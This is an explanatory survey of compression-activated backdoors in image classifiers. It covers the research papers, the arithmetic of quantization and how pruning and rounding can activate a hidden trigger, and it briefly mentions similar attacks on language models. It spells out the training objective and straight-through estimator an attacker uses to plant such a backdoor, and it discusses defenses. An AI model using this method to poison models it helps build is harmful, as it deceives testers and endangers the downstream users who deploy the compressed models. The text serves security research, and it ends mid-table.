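# Backdoors in image classifiers that activate when the model is pruned or quantized

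## What is a backdoor that waits for compression?

A compression-activated backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that is inactive in the released model and becomes active when someone compresses the model. In an image classifier, the backdoor causes pictures with a certain mark, such as a small white square, to be misclassified into a class the attacker chose beforehand. Compression shrinks a trained network to fit the memory and processor of a phone, a camera or a microcontroller. Developers do this routinely, and common software frameworks include tools for it.

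*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes how a backdoored model, such as a traffic-sign classifier, could reach its users. The maker uploads it to a public repository, whose staff run the best available backdoor tests, find nothing and list the model. A developer downloads it, converts its 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, checks that it still reads signs correctly and builds it into an application. The application then misreads most signs in pictures that contain a white square. This scenario is hypothetical, but Tian and colleagues trained such classifiers for the final version of the paper, using GTSRB, a collection of more than 50,000 images of traffic signs in 43 classes. Classifiers with the ResNet-18 design correctly labelled an average of 98.5% of the test images with the white square before conversion and 2.9% after it. On images without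 the square, their accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.2%.

### The trigger and the activation condition

Ordinary backdoors predate those that wait for compression. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier for US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a special sticker on it. The mark that causes the wrong answer is called the trigger. A yellow Post-it note could serve as one, and the classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unmarked signs. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds marked images with false labels to the training data, so that the same weights learn both the normal task and how to recognize the trigger. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it scores well on held-out test images. None of those images carries the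 trigger, so a good score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

An ordinary backdoor works as soon as the model is released. Anyone who finds the trigger can demonstrate it, and detection methods use this, for example by searching for a small pattern that makes the model assign images of every class to the same class.

A compression-activated backdoor still needs a trigger pattern in the image, but the model must also have been compressed. Before compression, the trigger has no effect. A deployer who compresses the model and gives it only images without the trigger will see a normal classifier.

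In some related attacks, compression causes the damage without any trigger in the input, which affects how easily a deployer would notice. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, built both an attack of this kind and a backdoor that needs a trigger. In the first, which they call "indiscriminate", a ResNet-18 model had 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but only 10% after conversion to 8 bits, the same as guessing. A single accuracy check after conversion would expose it. Their backdoor attack needs both compression and a white square in the corner of the image, and it leaves accuracy on ordinary images intact. For language models, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, point to attacks in which quantization brings out harmful output with no special input pattern.

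The word "dormant" sometimes describes any backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses it only for a backdoor that has no effect even when the trigger is in the image. The stricter sense is the useful one here because a tester who correctly guessed the trigger, such as a white square, and added it to an image would still see no effect in the released model.

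### Quantization, pruning and weight clustering

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, the weights, and passes the results, the activations, to the next. The released, full-precision model stores its weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization replaces them, and usually the activations too, with low-precision numbers, most often 8-bit integers, of which there are only 256. The usual conversion of a weight *w* into an integer *q* is

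q = round(w / s) + z

and the inverse, which gives the value that the integer represents, is

ŵ = s · (q − z).

The scale *s* is the distance between neighbouring values that a quantized weight can take. The zero point *z* is the integer that stands for the real number zero. Because *z* is an integer, zero is converted without error, which matters because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros. Finally, clamping moves any integer outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) presents a mapping of this form for running networks on mobile processors entirely in integer arithmetic.

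Suppose that the weights of one layer run from −0.64 to 0.64, and that the converter uses a simple example rule from Tian and colleagues, which sets *z* to 0 and *s* to the width of the range divided by 256. The scale *s* is then 0.005. A weight of 0.0123 is 2.46 steps from zero, so it rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.010. A weight of 0.0127 is 2.54 steps from zero, so it rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.015. No weight moves by more than half a step, except for the few at the very top of the range, which clamping pulls down. The attack is possible because anyone who knows the rule can work out each of these small shifts in advance.

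Weights stay fixed once training ends, so a converter can read their range from the model. Activations depend on the image, so the deployer chooses their range by running a calibration set of sample images through the network and recording the values that appear. Tian and colleagues followed common practice and used 1,000 images drawn at random from the training data. Quantizing a finished model this way, without retraining it, is called post-training quantization.

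Quantization takes little work and makes models much smaller and faster. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, reported models a quarter of the original size that ran two to three times faster on ordinary processors and up to ten times faster on some specialised ones. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original for a wide variety of networks. Some small processors cannot do floating-point arithmetic, so deployers must quantize models to run on them. Quantization can also go wrong without any attacker. When Krishnamoorthi quantized one version of MobileNet, a network meant for phones, with a single scale for each layer, its accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark fell from 70.9% to 0.1%. With a separate scale for each filter, it was 70.3%. Deployers therefore have good reason to measure accuracy after quantization, but they have had less reason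 to check for anything else.

Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. In magnitude pruning, the simplest form, the deployer sets a threshold and deletes every weight whose absolute value lies below it. Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, did this to the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 and retrained what remained, ending up with 9 and 13 times fewer weights, respectively, and no loss of accuracy. Deleting scattered weights saves storage, but it leaves matrices with scattered zeros, which ordinary hardware doesn't process much faster. Filter pruning avoids this problem by removing whole filters, for example those whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves a smaller network without scattered zeros. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position of the image to produce one channel of the layer's output.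 Automatic tools decide how much to cut from each layer, given an overall pruning rate or a minimum accuracy. Tian and colleagues cite a case in which pruning made a classifier eight times faster on a Samsung Galaxy S10 phone.

Weight clustering keeps all the weights but makes many of them share one value. The k-means algorithm sorts a layer's weights into *k* groups so as to minimize the sum of squared distances between the weights and the centre of their group. Each weight then takes the value of its group's centre, and the file stores a short list of centres and each weight's group number. In an example from Han and colleagues, sixteen 32-bit weights take up 512 bits. With four shared values, the list takes up 4 × 32 bits and the group numbers 16 × 2 bits, which reduces the total to 160 bits, a factor of 3.2. Han and colleagues treat clustering as a form of quantization, though the shared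 values need not be evenly spaced like those of an 8-bit converter.

In 2015, researchers compressed networks to save storage and energy. Apple's App Store would not download apps above 100 MB without Wi-Fi, and AlexNet took up 240 MB. Pruning, clustering and lossless coding reduced it to 6.9 MB. Fetching a 32-bit number from main memory also took about 700 times as much energy as adding two such numbers, so a network small enough to stay in the processor's own memory used less battery power.

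### What the attacker needs, and how researchers measure it

The attack has four requirements, and Tian and colleagues write them as one formula. Let *f* be the released model and *f̂* the compressed one, *x* a clean image with true label *y*, *x*ₜᵣ the same image with the trigger added, and *t* the attacker's target class. For every image and label in the task's data,

f(x) = y, f̂(x) = y, f(xₜᵣ) = y, f̂(xₜᵣ) = t.

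| | Clean image | Image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | true label | true label |
| Compressed model | true label | attacker's target class |

The model gives a wrong answer in only one of the four cells. The correct answers in the left column let it pass accuracy checks both before and after compression. The upper right cell distinguishes this attack from the one in *BadNets*, because a tester who stamps the trigger on images still gets correct labels from the released model. Ma and colleagues state the same four conditions, and Yang and colleagues repeated them in June 2026, so the definition has stayed the same while attacks and defences have changed. In practice, no model meets the conditions for every image, so researchers report percentages.

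The table reports three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Triggered accuracy is the share of images with the trigger that the model still classifies correctly. It should be high in the released model, meaning the trigger has no influence. Attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker wants this rate to be low before compression and high afterwards.

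Triggered accuracy and attack success rate are not exact opposites. The model can misclassify a triggered image without assigning it to the target class, and images that already belong to the target class are still classified correctly when the attack works perfectly. In a ten-class task with classes of equal size, a perfect attack therefore leaves a triggered accuracy of about 10%. Tian and colleagues exclude images of the target class when they calculate attack success, so their compressed MobileNet models on CIFAR-10 can have a triggered accuracy of 10.3% and an attack success rate of 99.7%. Hong and colleagues, who study several attacks, define attack success more broadly, as how much more the full-precision and quantized versions differ in behaviour than they do for clean models. Percentages from the two papers therefore need some care when compared.

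### Trainer, tester and deployer

Tian and colleagues describe an attack involving three parties. A malicious trainer fully controls the training process and publishes the model. The trainer does not compress the model and cannot dictate the compression settings, but knows that someone will probably compress it and roughly how. A model tester, perhaps a repository maintainer or an independent security service, applies current detection methods to the submitted model without considering that someone will compress it later. The deployer relies on the tester's verdict, compresses the model, checks its accuracy and uses it. The attack succeeds if the original model passes the tester's examination and the compressed version has a working backdoor on the deployer's device.

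Only the trainer is malicious in this attack, and the compression tool works as documented. In two related attacks, the attacker instead acts during compression. *RIBAC* (2022) assumes a clean original model and an attacker who inserts the backdoor while compressing it. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), the attacker manipulates the quantization algorithm and leaves the training alone.

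The attack relies on the security test happening before compression. Publishers often release the full-precision version because each user can download the same file and quantize it for their own hardware, a practice Hong and colleagues call "one-model-fits-all". Ma and colleagues give three practical reasons why a cautious user might not test again after quantizing. First, detection methods are designed for floating-point models, and some need internal quantities that a user cannot readily get from a file converted for a phone. Second, integer models run very slowly on an ordinary PC. Theirs took about six seconds per image, or about 83 hours for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Third, a user who makes several quantized versions for different devices would have to test each one, whereas a single inspection of the original seems to cover them all.

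The first reason has since gained some support from work on ordinary backdoors. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences. Only one found the backdoors in the full-precision models, and it found none after the models were converted to 8-bit integers, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. The argument is still a conjecture about what people do, though, and it is not entirely convincing. Ma and colleagues assume a user who lacks the skill and computing power to examine a quantized model but has enough of both to run research-grade detectors on the original. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by having a repository run the tests, but they acknowledged in 2021 that such testing was not yet common and expected it to become relevant in the near future.

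They also acknowledge that once people know of the problem, it "can trivially be defended" by checking the step that the attacker exploits, which here means testing the compressed model. They assume deployers skip this test because few had heard of the danger and because the tests take a lot of computation, with one leading method requiring thousands of specially trained models for comparison. The first reason weakens as more is published on the subject, and the second depends on how much computation the detectors need and how reliable they are.

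### The first papers

Three groups published versions of the attack between April and November 2021. Tian and colleagues released the first version of *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* in April, and claimed in it to be the first to use compression to hide a backdoor in a model. They covered both pruning and 8-bit quantization, using the quantization tools of PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. Ma and colleagues released their code and a preprint in August. Their main target was TensorFlow Lite, Google's tool for converting models to run on phones and embedded devices, which they then considered the only such tool ready for commercial products. Hong and colleagues published a quantization attack in November that also covered precisions below 8 bits. The final version of the Tian paper describes the other two as concurrent work.

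Researchers have not settled on a name for these backdoors. Tian's group calls them "compression artifact" backdoors, Ma's group uses "PQ backdoor", for post-training quantization, and Yang and colleagues use "quantization-conditioned backdoors", which leaves out pruning. Researchers are also still finding new conditions that activate them. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, report that low-rank compression, which replaces a matrix of weights with a simpler approximation, can activate a hidden backdoor.

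## Why can an ordinary deployment step activate a backdoor?

Quantization can activate a backdoor because rounding discards information. Many full-precision models round to the same quantized model, and some behave quite differently from it. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can start from a quantized model in which the trigger works and look for a full-precision model that rounds to it but ignores the trigger.

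### Many models, one quantized model

A converter that rounds to the nearest step changes every weight within half a step of a permitted value to that value. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. With the scale of 0.005 used earlier, all weights between 0.0075 and 0.0125 are stored as the integer 2, which converts back to 0.010. The 32-bit format can represent about 5.7 million different numbers in that interval.

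Each weight in a network can move within its own interval independently of the others. In a space with one dimension per weight, the full-precision models that share a quantized version fill a box around it, with sides one scale long. These models can behave differently from one another before conversion.

Ma and colleagues start with a model that has an ordinary, active backdoor, so its quantized version has one too. They then retrain the full-precision weights until the trigger stops working, but keep each weight within half a quantization step of its starting value. If the weights started close to values the quantized model can represent, they still round to the same integers, and the quantized model keeps its backdoor. The scale must also stay the same, because changing it would move the rounding boundaries throughout the layer. In a ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10, this retraining reduced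 the full-precision model's attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.6%, but the quantized version of the retrained model still had a rate of 99.7%.

There may be no harmless full-precision model that rounds to a given backdoored quantized model. Without clamping, rounding moves each weight by at most s/2, half the spacing between quantized values, which is very little with 8-bit integers. Whether these shifts activate a backdoor depends on how they add up across many weights.

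### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A single-layer classifier adds up a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The trigger is a white square of 25 pixels. Each pixel feeds one input, which is 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise, and a weight of 0.056 connects each input to the score of the attacker's target class. On one image, the true class leads the target class by 2.

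In the full-precision model, the trigger adds 25 × 0.056 = 1.4 to the target's score. The true class still leads by 0.6, so the trigger fails. When a deployer quantizes the model with a scale of 0.1, 0.056 is rounded to 0.1, the nearest permitted value. The trigger then adds 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, and the target class wins by 0.5.

| | Full-precision model | Quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 25 weights | 0.056 | 0.1 |
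| Added to the target's score by the trigger | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Lead of the true class with the trigger | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Lead of the true class without the trigger | 2 | 2 |

Clean images leave the 25 inputs at zero, and zero times any weight is zero. The change in these weights therefore does not affect the model's output on clean images, and an accuracy check would not reveal it.

In this example, the attacker can also choose weights that hide the backdoor until the model is quantized. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1, so models with different weights in that range can have the same quantized version. In the full-precision model, the trigger succeeds if the 25 weights are above 0.08 and fails if they are below it, because it then adds less than 2. A tester who tried the trigger on the full-precision model would therefore find a backdoor if the weights were 0.12 but not if they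 were 0.056, although both models are the same after quantization.

In a real network, few weights respond to the trigger alone, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image and clean photographs contain bright patches too. Later layers can amplify or suppress a shift in an earlier layer's output. Quantization also rounds the activations and all the other weights, including those that support the true class. An attacker therefore cannot work out suitable weights by hand and has to find them through training.

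The scale in the example is also coarse. With a scale of 0.005, the 25 weights could raise the target's score by at most 25 × 0.0025 = 0.0625, far short of the missing 0.6. An 8-bit attack has to combine small shifts in many more weights, usually across several layers. Yang and colleagues report that the effect of the shift in backdoored models comes from many layers rather than a single block. With fewer bits, the steps are larger, so each weight can shift further. In one experiment by Hong and colleagues, a VGG-16 model trained for the attack on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 29.3% in full precision, 30.8% at 8 bits and 96.2% at 4 bits. The attack failed at 8 bits on this network, but most of their other models had backdoors that worked at both bit widths.

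### Aligned and random errors

In the example, all 25 weights move up by 0.044, so the shifts add up to 1.1. Rounding errors in an ordinary model do not line up like this. If nobody chose the weights with the scale in mind, they fall more or less anywhere between two permitted values, and a fair approximation treats each error as an independent random number, uniform between −s/2 and s/2. The standard deviation of one such error is s/√12, which is about 0.029 for a scale of 0.1. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

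√25 × 0.1/√12 ≈ 0.14.

Random errors would have to shift the trigger's score by more than four standard deviations to add the missing 0.6. With *n* weights and inputs of 1, aligned errors can move the score by as much as *n*·s/2, while the standard deviation for independent errors is s·√(n/12). The first figure is √(3n) times the second, about 9 times for 25 weights and about 550 times for 100,000. The advantage of aligned errors grows with the size of the network, which helps explain why steps as small as those of 8-bit quantization can be enough to activate a backdoor.

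Pruning or quantizing a model can change its answers on chosen inputs while barely changing its average accuracy. On most clean images, the errors this step introduces largely cancel, and what remains is smaller than the true class's lead over the other classes. The attacker needs the errors to add up only along the direction that the trigger excites. Few images in a test set without the trigger point in that direction, so the average accuracy measured on it barely changes.

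Hong and colleagues measured how much quantization changes a model's behaviour when the model has not been trained to exploit quantization errors. They added random noise to the weights of 40 AlexNet models and then quantized them, and accuracy fell by at most 13 percentage points. They also trained 40 AlexNet models with ordinary backdoors. Quantization changed the attack success rate by about 10 points on average, and the differences varied more at 4 bits than at 6 or 8. When they trained an AlexNet model so that quantization would activate its backdoor, the attack success rate rose from 9.6% in full precision to 95.9% at 8 bits, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 83.5% to 82.4%.

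The shift of all the weights together can be written as

δ = Q(W) − W,

where *W* stands for the full-precision weights and *Q*(*W*) for the quantized ones. Yang and colleagues moved backdoored models part of the way along this shift, to *W* + αδ, and found that their behaviour changed gradually from benign to malicious. The worked example behaves in a similar way. The trigger adds 1.4 + 1.1α to the target's score and starts to succeed once α exceeds about 0.55. Other images have larger or smaller leads and change their label at other points, so the attack success rate rises by degrees.

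Yang and colleagues conclude that δ is a structured change, not random noise. The gradual transition is fairly weak evidence for this, because behaviour has to change somewhere on any path from a benign model to a backdoored one. The contrast with ordinary models is stronger evidence, because rounding errors of similar size cause no comparable change in their predictions.

Evans and Tanner have proved a limit on what a shift in the weights can do, even when all the errors work together. Let γ be the margin of an image, meaning the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Let *L* be a bound on how fast the scores can change as the weights change, and let ‖Δθ‖ be the size of the weight change, the square root of the sum of its squares. Compression can change the prediction for that image only if

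γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖.

Compression cannot activate a backdoor on that image if it is so mild that the right-hand side stays below the margin, however the attacker chose the weights. In the worked example only one score changes, so the factor √2 drops out. *L* is then √25 = 5, the size of the weight change is 5 × 0.044 = 0.22, and their product is 1.1. The trigger gains exactly this shift, so no other weight change of the same size could have produced a larger one.

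The limit is much looser for a deep network. Evans and Tanner tested it on a ResNet-18 model with a pruning-activated backdoor, using one image with a margin of 2.55. With 10% of the weights removed, the right-hand side was 1.61, below the margin, which ruled out a change of label. At 11% it rose to 5.40, above the margin, but the label did not change until 17%, when it had reached 72.87. They also had to estimate *L* numerically, so the safe range is only as reliable as that estimate. The theorem supports the common-sense view that very mild compression is harmless, but it gives deployers little guidance about the amounts used in practice.

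### Does the attack just make the model fragile?

A simpler explanation would be that the attacker makes the model fragile, so that any small disturbance of the weights upsets it. Hong and colleagues tested this idea with a standard measure of fragility, the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss, or training error, with respect to its weights, and its trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For a well-trained model, independent random errors of variance σ² in the weights raise the loss by roughly

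½ · σ² · trace(H).

A large trace therefore means that the model tolerates random errors badly.

Their first test was to train for fragility directly. They retrained an AlexNet model on CIFAR-10 to have a large Hessian trace and compared it with a model trained to lose accuracy when quantized. This attack had no trigger, so the comparison is of overall accuracy. At 8 bits, the fragile model's accuracy barely changed, from 82.6% in full precision to 82.4%, while the attacked model's fell from 81.2% to 22.3%. A third model, trained to be less confident in its answers, was also unharmed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the fragile model dropped to 26.1%, slightly below the attacked model's 32.7%, while a clean model kept 72.9%. Fragility can thus account for damage from coarse rounding, but it did not reproduce the attack at 8 bits, where individual errors are small.

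The group also measured the trace in models with the quantization-activated backdoor. For each of four network designs, they trained ten such models and computed the trace ten times on 200 random training images.

| Network | Clean model | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,096 ± 63 | 1,123 ± 170 |
| VGG-16 | 6,922 ± 265 | 3,427 ± 1,536 |
| ResNet-18 | 124 ± 5 | 907 ± 961 |
| MobileNetV2 | 844 ± 90 | 1,381 ± 451 |

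The backdoored AlexNet models were about as sensitive as the clean one. The VGG-16 models were less sensitive, and the other two designs were more sensitive on average, though the ResNet-18 results varied enormously between models. By contrast, the attack that ruins overall accuracy raised the trace of ResNet-18 about a hundredfold, to 12,451. A backdoor therefore does not require a model that is fragile in general. AlexNet is better evidence for this than VGG-16, because the 8-bit backdoor worked in AlexNet but failed in VGG-16.

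These results fit the aligned-error explanation. The trace averages over all directions in which the weights might move, and Hong and colleagues computed it on ordinary training images, so it reveals little about one direction that matters only when the trigger is present. They also looked for a few unusually large weights that might carry the attack and found none. The weights of their clean and attacked ResNet models had nearly the same distribution.

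### The role of nearest rounding

Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, traced the activation of these backdoors to the rule that sends each weight to the nearest permitted value. They rewrote quantization so that each weight's rounding direction becomes a separate choice. Leaving out clamping and the zero point, their formula is

Q(w) = s · (⌊w/s⌋ + R),

where ⌊w/s⌋ is *w*/*s* rounded down to a whole number and *R* is 1 if the weight goes up and 0 if it goes down. In the worked example, *w*/*s* is 0.56, which rounds down to 0. Nearest rounding sets *R* to 1 and produces 0.1.

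If a quantization backdoor works through rounding errors, reversing some of the rounding directions should weaken it. The weights with the largest errors should matter most, because they have the most room to carry the attack. One experiment tested both predictions by reversing the rounding of up to 10% of the weights in three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with the attack of Ma and colleagues. Reversing the 10% of weights with the largest errors reduced the attack success rate almost to zero at both 8 and 4 bits. Choosing the weights with the smallest errors was less effective.

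Each reversal changes a quantized weight by exactly one step, so the size of the change per weight doesn't explain why the two selections affected the backdoor differently. A weight with a large error lies almost halfway between two permitted values, so reversing its rounding still keeps it fairly close to its original value. In the worked example, reversal sends 0.056 to 0 instead of 0.1, which replaces a shift of +0.044 with one of −0.056. The errors stay about the same size but now work against the trigger. In the 8-bit models, clean accuracy suffered less than the backdoor. At 4 bits, clean accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell sharply, perhaps because some of the same weights serve both the backdoor and the normal task. The group's repair based on this finding therefore chooses reversals more selectively.

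In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a backdoor to activate when every weight rounds in the direction opposite to nearest rounding. Under that rule, the model had 92.1% clean accuracy and a 98.6% attack success rate, which shows that nearest rounding is not essential. Existing attacks depend on it because it is the usual rule, so attackers can expect deployers to use it. If deployers all switched to another fixed rule, an attacker who knew it could train for that one. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes how a malicious tool can insert a backdoor into a clean model just by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down.

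Stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random with the nearer value more likely, would be harder to exploit. A weight of 0.056 would go up to 0.1 with probability 56% and otherwise down to 0. On average, 14 of the 25 weights in the example would go up, and the trigger would add 1.4, the same as before quantization. The trigger succeeds only if at least 21 weights go up, which would happen about three times in a thousand. Yang and colleagues analyze only deterministic rounding, so their analysis does not establish how real attacks would fare under stochastic rounding.

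Experiments with random noise give mixed evidence on whether a backdoor depends on an exact pattern of rounding. When Ma and colleagues added a little noise to the weights before quantization, the resulting integers changed by at most about one, for example from 54 to 53 or 55, which was enough to disrupt the backdoor. Hong and colleagues added noise of the same size as the rounding errors, and their ResNet-18 backdoor survived, with attack success rates of 97.8% at 8 bits and 98.5% at 4 bits. We would expect the first result from the worked example, but not the second. The second backdoor possibly survived because Hong and colleagues trained it to work at several precisions at once. Each precision rounds the weights differently, so a backdoor that works at all of them may depend less on exact rounding. Whatever the reason, an attacker does not always need to predict the integer that every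 weight will receive.

### Which other deployment steps could do the same?

The same argument applies to deployment steps other than conversion to integers if the attacker can predict roughly what the step will do, the step changes how the model computes its answers, and the deployer carries it out after the security inspection. If a tester examines the converted model instead, the backdoor is already active during the test.

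An attacker doesn't have to predict the quantization settings exactly, but a change in the scale can defeat the attack. In the worked example, a scale of 0.03 would turn 0.056 into 0.06, so the trigger would add only 1.5 and fail. Hong and colleagues trained models to lose their accuracy when a converter uses one scale for each whole layer, then quantized them with a separate scale for each filter. The attack failed on ResNet-18, which kept its full 93.2% accuracy at 8 bits, but MobileNetV2 still fell to 10%. When the attacker had trained with separate scales for each filter, the attack usually worked under both methods, so preparing for the right setting can make up for some uncertainty.

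A deployment step that preserves every weight exactly, such as lossless compression of the model file, cannot activate a backdoor, because unpacking the file restores the same weights and therefore the same predictions. Pruning and weight clustering change the weights, so an attacker could in principle use them to activate a backdoor, as with rounding.

Low-rank compression can activate a backdoor without any rounding. It splits a matrix of weights into components of decreasing strength and drops the weakest. Evans and Tanner show that this changes the prediction for an image when the dropped components' contribution to the true class's lead is larger than the lead itself. An attacker can use those components to suppress the trigger's effect until the model is compressed. In their VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10, the last layer had ten components. With all ten, the attack success rate was 10.1%,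 about the rate expected if the trigger had no effect. Removing the two weakest raised it to 96.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%.

Some attacks use steps other than pruning or quantization. Li and colleagues mention backdoors that become active when a user fine-tunes a model for a new task or converts it into a network that can stop early on easy images. Fine-tuning is less predictable than rounding because the result depends on the user's data. Ma and colleagues note that one fine-tuning attack requires some knowledge of the new task, especially of the class the attacker wants to target. They also mention an attack on images that exploits the routine shrinking of large pictures to the size a model accepts.

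Ma and colleagues reported their attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team. According to their paper, which is the only source for the reply, the team confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite could not prevent the attack, because the cause lies in the general design of post-training quantization. This is consistent with other evidence, including the attack's success against PyTorch Mobile. Deployers still have some defense, since Li and colleagues could disrupt existing backdoors by changing the direction of rounding. But a converter that applies a published, fixed rule to every model will always map many full-precision models to one quantized model, and an attacker can run the same converter before releasing anything.

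## How is an image classifier trained so that rounding its weights activates a backdoor?

The attacker trains the full-precision model that users will download together with a simulated quantized copy, which the training program creates by rounding the model's current weights. Each training step adjusts the weights so that the trigger activates the backdoor in the copy but has no effect on the full-precision model. Tian and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both use this method. Ma and colleagues instead train in two stages, first planting an ordinary backdoor and then suppressing it in full precision.

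### The joint objective

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The attacker chooses the desired label, which can differ between the full-precision model and its rounded copy.

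As before, *f* is the released model, *f̂* its quantized copy, *x* a clean image with true label *y*, *x*ₜᵣ the same image with the trigger, and *t* the target class. Let *l* be the cross-entropy. Tian and colleagues minimize

L = Σ [ L₃₂(x, y) + α · L₈(x, y) ],

where the sum runs over the training images. The two parts are the loss of the 32-bit model,

L₃₂(x, y) = (1 − β) · l(f(x), y) + β · l(f(xₜᵣ), y),

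and the loss of the simulated 8-bit copy,

L₈(x, y) = (1 − γ) · l(f̂(x), y) + γ · l(f̂(xₜᵣ), t).

The full-precision loss L₃₂ is low when the released model gives the true label both with and without the trigger. The quantized loss L₈ is low when the quantized copy gives the true label to clean images and the target class to images with the trigger. Each loss therefore has two terms, and the four terms match the four requirements set out earlier. Only the term for triggered images in the quantized copy uses a false label. α sets how much the copy counts relative to the released model, while β and γ set the balance between clean and triggered images within each loss. In the quantization experiments, all four terms counted equally.

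The program recreates the copy at every step by rounding the released model's current weights, so any change to a weight can affect both losses. Without L₈ there would be no backdoor. To test whether L₃₂ is also necessary, Tian and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with L₈ alone, and a standard detector could then tell the full-precision models from clean ones. We would expect this, because 8-bit rounding normally changes a model so little that a backdoor in the copy will usually work in the original too.

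### Training through a rounding step

A training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker can't use the true gradient of L₈ this way because the copy's weights are rounded. With a scale of 0.1, weights of 0.056 and 0.057 both become 0.1, so the copy behaves identically in both cases and L₈ stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero except at rounding boundaries such as 0.05, where the rounded value jumps and the gradient is undefined.

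The straight-through estimator solves this by treating rounding differently in the two halves of a training step. When the program computes the copy's outputs, it rounds the weights as a converter would. When it computes the gradients, it pretends that rounding left the weights unchanged. If ŵ is the rounded value of the weight *w*, the program uses

∂L₈/∂w ≈ ∂L₈/∂ŵ.

This is usually wrong for a single small step, because a slight change to 0.056 does not change the copy. But many small steps in the same direction eventually move the weight across a rounding boundary, which changes the copy.

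The single-layer classifier from the earlier example shows how the two losses work together. Its true class leads by 2 without the trigger and the quantization scale is 0.1, so the backdoor stays inactive until quantization if the 25 equal weights are between 0.05 and 0.08.

Suppose training starts with weights of 0.03. They round to 0, so the trigger has no effect on the copy and L₈ is high. The estimated gradient of L₈ pushes the weights up more strongly than L₃₂ pushes them down, until they pass 0.05 and the copy's weights jump to 0.1. If training starts at 0.12 instead, both the copy and the full-precision model have the backdoor, and L₃₂ pushes the weights down. Once the copy's weights are 0.1, the target class leads by 0.5 in the copy. With two classes and equal weighting, the pushes balance when the true class leads by the same amount in the full-precision model. This happens at a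 weight of 0.06, since 2 − 25 × 0.06 = 0.5. Training a real network also involves clean images, which this example leaves out, and the program has to find a compromise across millions of weights.

Developers use the same technique legitimately in quantization-aware training, where they simulate rounding while the model learns so that it stays accurate after they quantize it. The simulation rounds each weight and converts it straight back to a floating-point number, which allows training to run on ordinary graphics processors. Tian and colleagues used PyTorch's built-in tools for this. An attacker has to add little beyond a second set of labels for the rounded copy.

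### What the simulation leaves out

Tian and colleagues simulated only the rounding of weights, although the deployer will quantize the activations too. If the backdoor relied on rounding errors in the activations, it might fail when the deployer's calibration images produced a different range. Weight rounding doesn't depend on these images, so the attacker can predict it better. Skipping activation rounding also saves time, because the program doesn't have to collect activations and search for a suitable range at every training step.

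For two of the three networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, Tian and colleagues also simulated rounding in only the later layers during training, although the deployer would quantize all of them. Rounding every layer in training often made the attack less successful. The mean attack success rate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 42.3% with all layers rounded and 99.1% with only the later ones rounded. For MobileNet on GTSRB, the figures were 48.8% and 96.6%. ResNet-18 on GTSRB reached almost 100% either way. Tian and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may arise because the straight-through estimator's errors build up as the signal passes through many rounded layers.

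Surprisingly, simulating the deployer's converter more accurately made the attack less reliable. The attacker therefore does not need to reproduce the conversion exactly during training, provided the simulated part predicts the real effect well enough.

### How well the backdoor worked

Tian and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with the networks VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet. They converted the models with PyTorch's 8-bit quantization for ARM processors, the kind found in most phones, and calibrated it on training images. For each combination of dataset and network, they trained five backdoored models, each with a different target class. The table gives the means, in per cent, from the first version of their paper, with the standard deviation of the attack success rate across the five models. The first column shows the average accuracy of ten models trained without a backdoor.

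| Dataset and network | Clean model, accuracy | Released model, clean accuracy | Released model, triggered accuracy | Quantized model, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 80.0 ± 37.2 |
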